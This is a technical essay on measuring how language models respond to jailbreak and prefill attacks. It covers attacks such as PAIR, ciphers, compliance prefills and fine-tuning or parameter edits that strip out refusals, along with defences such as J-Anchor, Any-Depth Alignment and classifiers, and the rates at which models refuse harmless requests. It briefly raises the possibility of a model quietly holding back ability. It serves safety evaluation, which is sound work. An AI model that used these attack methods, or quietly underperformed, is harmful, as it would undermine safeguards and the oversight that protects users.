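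More recent evidence supports the separate marks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six scoring methods on the same judge model. StrongREJECT and JADES, which divides each request into smaller criteria, agreed best with human labels. All six did worse on a set of answers that contained no refusals, so testers can probably measure r more reliably than h.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) provides a more objective version of h for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The benchmark has 110 basic harmful tasks, each requiring two to eight tools. Most of the score comes from fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent an email to the right address, and an agent can earn partial credit. A separate judge looks for refusals in all the agent's messages, because an agent may use several tools before it refuses. The average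 score on the tasks the agent did not refuse then measures how well it carries out harmful tasks when it tries.

Each harmful task also has a harmless twin. For example, the twin of ordering a forged passport is reporting a lost one to a consulate. If a model scores badly on both the twins and the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse, it probably lacks the ability. If it does well only on the twins, the attack may have damaged its performance, or the model may be holding back without openly refusing.

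*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses the same comparison to study defences. The defences lowered agents' scores on harmless tasks, but scores on the tasks the agents did not refuse suggest that much of the loss came from extra refusals rather than failed attempts.

### Questions with known answers

It takes expertise to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions. For example, they instructed or fine-tuned a model to refuse mathematics, attacked it until it answered, and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. They define the *jailbreak tax* as

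(original accuracy − accuracy among non-refusals) / original accuracy

where the original accuracy is that of the model before it learned to refuse the questions.

The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy a model loses under an attack, varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved only about 8% of the problems. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy very little. How often an attack stopped refusals did not predict how much accuracy the model lost.

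Nikolić and colleagues did not find that larger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken, but a newer study by Anthropic did. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 attacks on Claude models with biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Differences between the attacks may explain why the studies disagree. Of the 28 attacks, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. PAIR changes the wording around the question, and a more capable model may not be much better at ignoring that wording.

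Zhu and colleagues also found that attacks do more damage to reasoning than to recall. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. They still advise developers not to count on lost ability when arguing that a model is safe. (Their accuracy figure covers all questions, so any refusals would add to the measured loss, whereas Nikolić and colleagues leave refusals out.)

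### What a prefill does to ability

Most of these attacks change the request. Struppek and colleagues measured the effect of prefills directly by giving three models harmless questions with the same families of prefix they had used for harmful requests. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Almost every family of prefills lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on MATH-500, which was 96.2% without a prefill, by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three families that worked best on harmful requests lowered it by 17, 38 and 34 points. On GPQA Diamond, the average loss was 14.8 points. These prefills also made the model skip its reasoning, which probably explains much of the loss. A prefill written for this model, which left the reasoning in place, lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond.

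Skipping the reasoning can't explain all of the loss, since the loss ranged from 10 to 54 points among prefixes that all skipped it. The prefix's wording must matter too. A run that skipped the reasoning but added no other words would show how much of the loss comes from each.

With most prefixes, the two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500, and a few prefixes slightly improved it. Accuracy fell mainly with prefixes that disrupt the text, for example by reversing words. These prefixes also had low attack success rates on harmful requests, which may be because the models refused or because the prefixes made their answers worse.

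Lower accuracy in mathematics did not make gpt-oss-120b safe. With its reasoning skipped, it still gave harmful answers to 90.5% of ClearHarm requests under the most effective family of prefixes. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests need facts more than reasoning, and that few on their list need specialised technical work. A prefix that makes a model much worse at mathematics might therefore prevent useful answers only to the more difficult harmful requests.

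### Comparing with an uncensored version

Harmless questions show how a prefix affects general ability, but not how well the model could answer the harmful requests. Uncensored models help show that. Struppek and colleagues tested uncensored versions of the same three models without a prefill, running each request five times. The table compares these versions with the ordinary models under prefills, and the shares are calculated from their rates.

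| Model | Uncensored, 5 attempts | Best prefix family, 5 attempts | Share of uncensored rate | Any prefix, 115 attempts | Share of uncensored rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 0.41 | 75.4% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 0.95 | 97.2% | 1.06 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.92 | 100% | 1.02 |

Dividing a model's unsafe rate by that of its uncensored version accounts for requests the model couldn't answer usefully even if it tried. Qwen3-Next Thinking's unsafe rate of 32.4% is 41% of the rate its uncensored version reached with the same number of attempts, so something besides a general lack of ability was still limiting its unsafe answers. The other two models were close to their uncensored rates. Struppek and colleagues say that the uncensored models roughly match the prefill results when the attacker can use every prefix, but that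 comparison gives the uncensored models 5 attempts and the prefill attacker 115. This difference is probably why two of the shares in the last column are above 1.

Answers can differ in quality even when the rate is near the reference. Struppek and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 compare the best prefilled answer to each request with the best uncensored one on clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it chose the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases. It chose the uncensored answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. A tailored prefix raised the share of cases in which it chose the Thinking model's prefilled answer from 7.8% to 28.5%.

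This is the opposite of what we would expect from the mathematics scores. The model that lost the most accuracy gave better harmful answers when prefilled than the two that lost almost none. So accuracy on harmless questions is a poor guide to the quality of harmful answers, at least across these three models. The references may partly explain this. Struppek and colleagues mention that removing a model's refusals may have reduced its general ability, which would make its ordinary version look better by comparison.

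### How removing refusals can damage a model

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares two ways of removing refusals from six models. The first fine-tunes them on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful. The second edits their parameters so that they can no longer produce the internal refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues identified. Fine-tuning lowered scores on general tasks by 13.4% on average, compared with 2.2% for the edit. Fine-tuning also made the models invent much more when summarising documents.

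A damaged model can refuse less and still be less useful to an attacker. After fine-tuning, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B refused 34.8% of StrongREJECT requests, down from 81.2%, but its success rate on a separate list of requests for help with cyberattacks also fell, from 80.5% to 60.1%. The edit barely affected that success rate, but the model still refused 70.6% of StrongREJECT requests.

Both faults can make the reference's unsafe rate, Uᵣ, too low, which makes Uₖ / Uᵣ too high. Suppose a prefilled model has an unsafe rate of 45% and a good reference would reach 90%. The correct share is 0.5, but a damaged reference that reaches only 60% gives 0.75, which makes the prefix seem to have removed more of the model's protection than it did. Before using a reference, a tester should check that it rarely refuses and still does well on harmless tasks. It would also help to try two methods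 of removing refusals and keep the version with the higher harmful score.

Other researchers use uncensored models to measure how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards hold back. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) defines the *safety gap* as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model without safeguards. It estimates these capabilities by multiplying accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge by the rate of compliance with open-ended dangerous requests. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the gap grows with size in Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models contain more knowledge, so more becomes available when their refusals are removed.

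Multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy gives only a rough estimate of its "effective dangerous capability", and the measure's creators call it limited. If a model complies with half of all requests and knows the answers to half, the product is 25%. The true share of requests that get a correct and compliant answer could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on whether the model refuses the ones it knows most about. Guessing also inflates the product. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing but always complies scores about 25%. Abbott's formula, which adjusts insecticide results for the share of insects that die without a spray, would correct this if the guessing rate were used in place of that share.

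### A defence that random changes can match

The same ambiguity affects claims about defences. J-Anchor, from Yang and colleagues, monitors a model's internal refusal signal and strengthens it when a prefill weakens it. On StrongREJECT, it cut Gemma 4's attack success rate from 82.7% to 0% after a short prefix and from 92.3% to 0% after 500 tokens. These results seem to show that the model could refuse again.

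As a control, Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure along random directions in the model's internal state, which have no particular connection to refusal. Gemma 4's attack success rate still fell to 0.3% with both prefixes. We therefore can't tell from the attack success rate whether J-Anchor restored refusal in Gemma 4 or disrupted the model in a way that happened to stop harmful answers.

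The control is more favourable to J-Anchor in the other three models. With random changes, attacks still succeeded 34.5% to 49.5% of the time after the short prefix and 53.0% to 80.5% after the long one. With J-Anchor, they succeeded at most 3.8% of the time after the short prefix and 11.5% after the long one, so the direction of the change clearly mattered there. But random changes also stopped between a quarter and a half of the successful attacks with the short prefix, and a tester without this control would have attributed the whole improvement to restored refusals.

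Yang and colleagues don't report how often Gemma 4 refused in the random run, or whether its answers made sense. The model may have refused, since a random change could trigger refusals by chance, or it may have written nonsense. When they rescored their main results with a second judge, they counted empty answers as safe, so a defence that made the model return only empty answers would have received a perfect safety score.

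In J-Anchor's own tests, the defended models' results on mathematics stayed close to those of the undefended models. But the defence switches on only when the model classes a request as risky, so it should stay off for most maths problems. The results therefore show that the defence has little effect on ordinary use, but not how it affects a model's writing when it is active.

Another defence in the same comparison adds a fixed refusal signal to every request. It cut Llama-3.1's unsafe rate after a short prefix from 70.9% to 46.6%, as scored by the second judge, but it also cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 84% to 4%. The drop in accuracy is ambiguous, because the model may have refused the problems or failed to solve them.

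A better test would keep the defence on while the model answers harmless questions that follow the same prefixes, and would label each answer as a refusal, a correct answer or a failed attempt. If Gemma 4 gave clear refusals with J-Anchor but nonsense with random changes, their near-zero attack success rates would have different causes, and only J-Anchor would have restored refusal.

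## Which differences between models does the ratio hide?

A normalised unsafe rate (NUR) of 0.5 means a refusal prefix halved a model's rate of unsafe answers. It doesn't show how often the model answered unsafely without the prefix, or why.

### Half of a lot and half of a little

Suppose a refusal prefix lowers a weak model's unsafe rate from 90% to 45% and a strong model's from 2% to 1%. Both have an NUR of 0.5. But out of 1,000 harmful requests, the weak model still answers 450 unsafely with the prefix, while the strong one answers 20 unsafely without it.

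The ratio is also much less precise for the strong model. With 1,000 requests in each run, its 95% interval is about 0.24 to 1.06, so the prefix may have had no effect. The weak model's interval is 0.47 to 0.54.

Even models with the same two raw rates can fail in different hazard categories. In this invented example, each model receives 100 requests in each of ten categories, and its unsafe rate falls from 10% to 5%.

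| | Unsafe answers, no prefix | Unsafe answers, refusal prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Even failures | 10 in every category | 5 in every category |
| Concentrated failures | 100 in one category, none elsewhere | 50 in that category, none elsewhere |
| Uneven response to the prefix | 10 in every category | none in five categories, 10 in each of the other five |

The model with concentrated failures never refuses in one category. If that category is malware, an average of 10% is badly misleading. For the model in the bottom row, the prefix removes all unsafe answers in five categories and leaves the unsafe rate unchanged in the other five. An NUR of 0.5 could wrongly suggest that the prefix halves the rate in every category.

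If every category has some unsafe answers without a prefix, the overall NUR is a weighted average of the categories' own ratios:

NUR = w₁ × NUR₁ + w₂ × NUR₂ + …

Each weight w is the category's share of all the unsafe answers without a prefix, so the categories where a model already fails most dominate its score. Two models tested on the same list can therefore have scores that mostly reflect different categories. The formula also gives every unsafe answer the same importance, whether it involves malware or tailored financial advice, which are both HEx-PHI categories.

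Reporting the counts for each category would solve this, but most tests are too small to give precise figures. Leong and colleagues used about 55 requests in their refusal test, or about five per category if they were spread evenly over HEx-PHI's 11 categories. The full list has 30 requests per category, and a model that gave no unsafe answers to those 30 could still have a true rate of unsafe answers of 11% there.

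### Two damaged models with similar harm scores

Leong and colleagues matched their explicit-harm and identity-shifted models on harm scores, then looked inside them.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state. Leong and colleagues built a probe for each layer of the undamaged model by averaging its internal states over harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. This difference is a direction, and a request scores as more harmful the further its state lies along it. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to the damaged models.

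In the undamaged model, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests well from about layer 14 onwards. The identity-shifted model gave almost the same curve. In the explicit-harm model, the probes were as accurate as in the undamaged model up to about layer 19, then became much less accurate.

Leong and colleagues conclude that explicit-harm training disrupts the harm signal as it passes through the upper layers. The signal may instead still be there in a different form. If training moved it to a new direction, a probe built on the undamaged model would miss it, but a probe trained on the damaged model could still detect it. That might explain why Tian and colleagues, who trained new probes after harmful fine-tuning, found the two kinds of request almost perfectly separable.

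A second internal difference is that explicit-harm training moved the model's internal states much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while identity shifting moved them about the same distance for both.

The models also differed in how they began their answers. A model gives each token a raw score, called a *logit*, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Leong and colleagues measured how much each attack changed the logits of common first words.

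| Opening | Explicit-harm model | Identity-shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Unfortunately" | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Average of all suppressed openings | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Average of all boosted openings | +4.1 | +3.9 |

Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by about 2.7. These averages therefore imply that the odds of opening with "Here" instead of "Sorry" typically rose about 1.2-million-fold in the explicit-harm model and 15,000-fold in the identity-shifted one. Both increases are large enough to turn most refusals into compliance, so the difference between them hardly shows in the answers.

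In both models, the final layer contributed most to the change, mainly by boosting agreeable openings. Only the explicit-harm attack also suppressed refusal words in the middle layers, roughly 18 to 23, where its harm signal fades.

Neither the matched harm scores nor the average boost to agreeable openings distinguishes the two models, and NUR does so only weakly. The upper-layer probes, the shift in internal states and the suppression of refusal openings all separate them clearly. Measuring the suppression of refusal openings probably takes the least compute, because it needs one prediction per request and no judge, but it requires access to the logits and to the undamaged model.

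A monitor that used these probes in the upper layers would miss harmful requests in the explicit-harm model. Leong and colleagues suggest reading the signal at layers 14 to 16 instead, where it stayed clear in both models. They also expect that steering a damaged model towards refusal from its earlier layers may fail, because its upper layers tend to override the signal. These findings come from a few versions of one 2023 model, so other models could break differently.

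Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between internal signals and written answers in newer models. Their defence, Any-Depth Alignment, interrupts an answer at regular intervals and inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. One version then lets the model write up to 20 more tokens and checks for a refusal. The other applies a probe to the model's internal state at the marker and stops the answer if the probe detects harm. On a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the version that relied on written refusals did poorly, but the probe caught nearly all harmful answers.

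The signal the probe reads also remained after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues took a Gemma-2-9B model trained to break off harmful answers and fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. Within 50 steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful prefix fell from 90% to 10%. When they fine-tuned the standard version for 1,000 steps, the probe still detected over 99% of the harmful answers. But the probe was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model itself would use the signal to refuse.

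### Models that notice the insertion

A model might stay safe after a compliance prefix because it detects that someone else wrote the prefix. The test would then overestimate how safe the model is when it starts a harmful answer itself, for instance through random sampling, because there would be no outside text to detect.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues measured this ability in eight models. They used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, because a model could reject a harmful prefix for its content alone. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings, which left 652 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Then they inserted text arguing for the option the model normally rejects.

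After the model responded, they asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own. They also recorded whether it had *reverted*, meaning that its final position moved away from the inserted one. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5.

| Where the inserted text stood | Detected | Reverted but did not detect | Detected but did not revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
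| At the start of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| As a complete earlier answer | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Opus 4.5 never misidentified its own text as inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the insertions in its reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none in any position. A prefill test that compared Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek V3 would therefore compare a model that can often detect insertions with one that rarely does.

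One experiment suggests that noticing the insertion can cause a model to resist it. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might not be its own, it reverted 17 to 45 percentage points more often, depending on where the inserted text was. The warning also made it reverse course more often when nobody had tampered with the text, from 1% to 12% of the time in the condition with a complete earlier answer.

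Other results suggest that detection explains only part of the resistance. Across all eight models, reverting depended most on whether the inserted text argued against the model's usual choice. For the Claude models, detection depended more on style. When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, but the rephrasing had little or no effect on how often Opus 4.5 reverted.

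Wang and colleagues also tried 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking, which are closer to a safety test. With insertions in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 reverted 87% of the time, compared with 49% on the harmless questions. Its accuracy at detecting insertions fell from 67% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or its own earlier mistake, and almost never suggested that someone had inserted the text. So a model can reliably resist objectionable text without recognising that the text was inserted.

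A model's answer to the follow-up question may also depend on whether it resisted the prefix. If it resisted, its response contradicts itself, and it may then treat the contradiction as a sign of tampering. When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought an earlier answer was not its own, it cited a contradiction about half the time. So if continuations are safer when the model detects the prefix, a tester can't conclude that detection made them safer.

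Formatting also reveals some insertions. Nearly all explanations for insertions in the reasoning mentioned a visible reasoning tag, which Opus 4.5 rarely writes for casual questions. In another experiment, the testing software had added hidden tags to some transcripts, and removing them changed how often Opus 4.5 claimed authorship by 24 percentage points on one set of chats. The tags didn't appear in the software's normal view, so testers should inspect the exact text that reaches the model.

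How often models detect prefixes also depends on how the tester asks. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. In a test where 14 models only had to continue a conversation, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering. A model may notice tampering without mentioning it, but these models also seldom acted differently after an insertion.

Suppose a model stays safe on 60% of requests after a compliance prefix and detects the prefix on 35%. The share of requests on which it stays safe without detecting the prefix could be anywhere from 25%, if every detection coincides with a safe answer, to 60%, if none does. Recording both outcomes for each request gives the exact share.

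A more direct check is to repeat the test with a prefix in the model's own style. When Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the inserted text five samples of Opus 4.5's answers to imitate, detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%, respectively. Opus 4.5 also reverted somewhat less often. If a model's unsafe rate rises when the prefix matches its style, the original result probably overstates how safely the model would behave after its own words.

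### When the service rejects the prefill

Some models, including the two in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, return an error when given a prefill, so there is no answer to score. If a tester's software records each error as a safe answer, the model's unsafe rate with a prefill is 0%, but the correct entry is "not measured" because the model generated no text.

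The error means that users of the service can't attack the model this way, which is a real protection. But that protection is a property of the service and doesn't belong in a ranking of how well models refuse, because the error doesn't show what the model would do if it received the prefill.

Anthropic's newest models also return an error for some edits to earlier turns of a conversation when the user sends back the model's reasoning with them. This error isn't evidence about refusals either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says it is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission.

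Some services may accept a prefill without making the model continue from it. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 continued an unfinished sentence in all three trials. In a failed trial, a model might greet the user as if starting a new answer, or repeat the prefix. If it starts a new answer and refuses, the tester has in effect repeated the run without a prefill. Testers can detect this problem by first checking whether the model continues a few harmless unfinished sentences.

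Testers also need to separate errors from refusals, and a model's refusals from a filter's. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request. When one does, the service returns a successful response marked as a refusal and names the classifier. Mythos 5 doesn't have these classifiers. Testers who compare the two models without checking the labels could attribute a classifier's refusals to Fable 5 itself.

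When only some requests return errors, the report should state how many. Suppose 40 of 100 prefilled requests return errors and 30 of the remaining 60 get unsafe answers. The unsafe rate among the answers is 50%, but the rate for all 100 requests could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how the model would have answered the other 40. Counting the errors as safe gives 30%, the figure most favorable to the model.

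Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the prefill tests on the older Claude models that Wang and colleagues used. Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to be retired on November 30, 2026, and Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027.

### Refusing harmless requests

NUR and retained refusal use only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything can look ideal. Zhang and colleagues tested several defences for Gemma-2-9B on harmful and harmless requests. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions.

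| Defence | Refused or stopped, AdvBench after 500 harmful tokens | XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Training to break off harmful answers | 58.1% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Asking the model to judge its own answer | 99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
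| Any-Depth Alignment, written refusal | 90.8% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Self-judging and Granite Guardian are almost equal on AdvBench, but self-judging raises far more false alarms on XSTest. The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless requests are used. Llama Guard 4 has one of the lowest rates on XSTest but by far the highest on MMLU, so testing only on XSTest would miss its main weakness. A report should include both ordinary requests and ones that merely sound dangerous.

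The rates for harmless requests don't all measure the same thing. For self-judging, the two classifiers and Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues counted how often the defence raised an alarm, which leaves out Gemma's own refusals. The rate that matters to users includes both. The probe raised an alarm on 0.4% of XSTest requests, but the probe can't make Gemma answer a request that Gemma would have refused, so users would still face refusals on at least 14.0%. For self-judging, the total could be anywhere from 20.6% to 34.6%, depending on how much the alarms overlap with Gemma's refusals.

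Harmless requests can also serve as a control for the prefix itself. Suppose two models each complete 95% of refusals on harmful requests after a refusal prefix. On harmless requests with the same prefix, the first model also completes 95%, while the second abandons most of the refusals and helps. NUR would be the same for both, even though only the second is responding to the content of the request and the first is merely continuing the text.

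### A report that lets readers compare two models

The following example compares two invented models, X and Y. Both were tested under these conditions:

- **Requests:** 400 harmful requests in eight categories of 50, with one answer per condition unless stated otherwise.
- **Refusal prefix:** the first 10 tokens of a refusal written for each request.
- **Compliance prefixes:** the first 5, 25 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer from an uncensored third model, identical for X and Y.
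- **Decoding:** temperature 1, with a limit of 4,000 new tokens, which no answer reached.
- **Judge:** a language model that reads the request and the whole answer, with the prefix marked, and labels only the new text as a refusal, harmful or neither.
- **Judge errors:** for each model, people checked 200 unsafe and 200 safe answers, drawn from all conditions. The judge missed 10 of the unsafe ones and flagged 2 of the safe ones.
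- **Rejected prefills:** none.

Brackets contain 95% intervals. Those for the two ratios use the paired results.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, no prefill | 40% (35–45%) | 4% (2.5–6.4%) |
| Unsafe, refusal prefix | 20% (16–24%) | 2% (1.0–3.9%) |
| Answers the refusal prefix made safe / unsafe | 90 / 10 | 8 / 0 |
| **NUR** | **0.50** (0.42–0.59) | **0.50** (0.31–0.82) |
| Unsafe, compliance prefix, 5 tokens | 55% (50–60%) | 12% (9–16%) |
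| Unsafe, compliance prefix, 25 tokens | 70% (65–74%) | 52% (47–57%) |
| Unsafe, compliance prefix, 100 tokens | 76% (72–80%) | 84% (80–87%) |
| Answers the 25-token prefix made safe / unsafe | 5 / 125 | 1 / 193 |
| **Retained refusal, 25 tokens** | **0.50** (0.44–0.57) | **0.50** (0.45–0.55) |
| Actual refusals, no prefill / 25 tokens | 210 / 60 | 380 / 188 |
| Unsafe at least once in five attempts, no prefill | 52% (47–57%) | 7% (5–10%) |
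| Unsafe at least once in five attempts, 25 tokens | 85% (81–88%) | 90% (87–93%) |
| Unsafe, 25 tokens in the model's own style | 71% (66–75%) | 63% (58–68%) |
| Detected the 25-token prefix when asked | 1% (0.4–2.5%) | 30% (26–35%) |
| Unsafe in the worst category, no prefill | 24 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Quality of harmful answers at 25 tokens, from 0 to 1 | 0.40 (0.37–0.43) | 0.80 (0.77–0.83) |
| Refused harmless requests with alarming words | 2% (0.9–4.6%) | 18% (14–23%) |
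| Refused ordinary harmless requests | 0% (0–1.5%) | 2% (0.9–4.6%) |

The models tie on both NUR and retained refusal, but without a prefill X is ten times as likely to give an unsafe answer. They tie on retained refusal partly because that measure counts every safe answer as a refusal, and half of X's safe answers with a 25-token prefill were not refusals. X kept 29% of its actual refusals and Y kept 49%.

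X and Y may not really be tied on NUR either. The judge raised 2 false alarms in 200, and at that 1% rate, about 4 of Y's 16 flagged answers without a prefill and about 4 of its 8 with the refusal prefix would be mistakes. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers Y's NUR to 0.33 and X's only to 0.49. But 2 in 200 is also consistent with a true rate of 3.6%, at which nearly all of Y's flagged answers would be mistakes. Y has only 24 flagged answers, so people should read them all.

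Y's failures are also concentrated in one category, which accounts for 14 of its 16 unsafe answers without a prefill, so its developer knows which category to work on. When the prefix matches the model's own style, Y's unsafe rate rises by 11 points, while X's barely changes. Some of Y's apparent robustness may therefore come from detecting that it didn't write the prefix.

Which model is safer depends on how people will use it. On a hosted service that blocks prefills, Y gives far fewer unsafe answers than X, but it also refuses more harmless requests. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can use a long prefix or try repeatedly, and Y loses its advantage. Y's harmful answers are also of higher quality. Multiplying the unsafe rate at 25 tokens by the average quality gives 0.42 for Y and 0.28 for X, so an attacker would get more useful help per request from Y, even though it complies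 less often.
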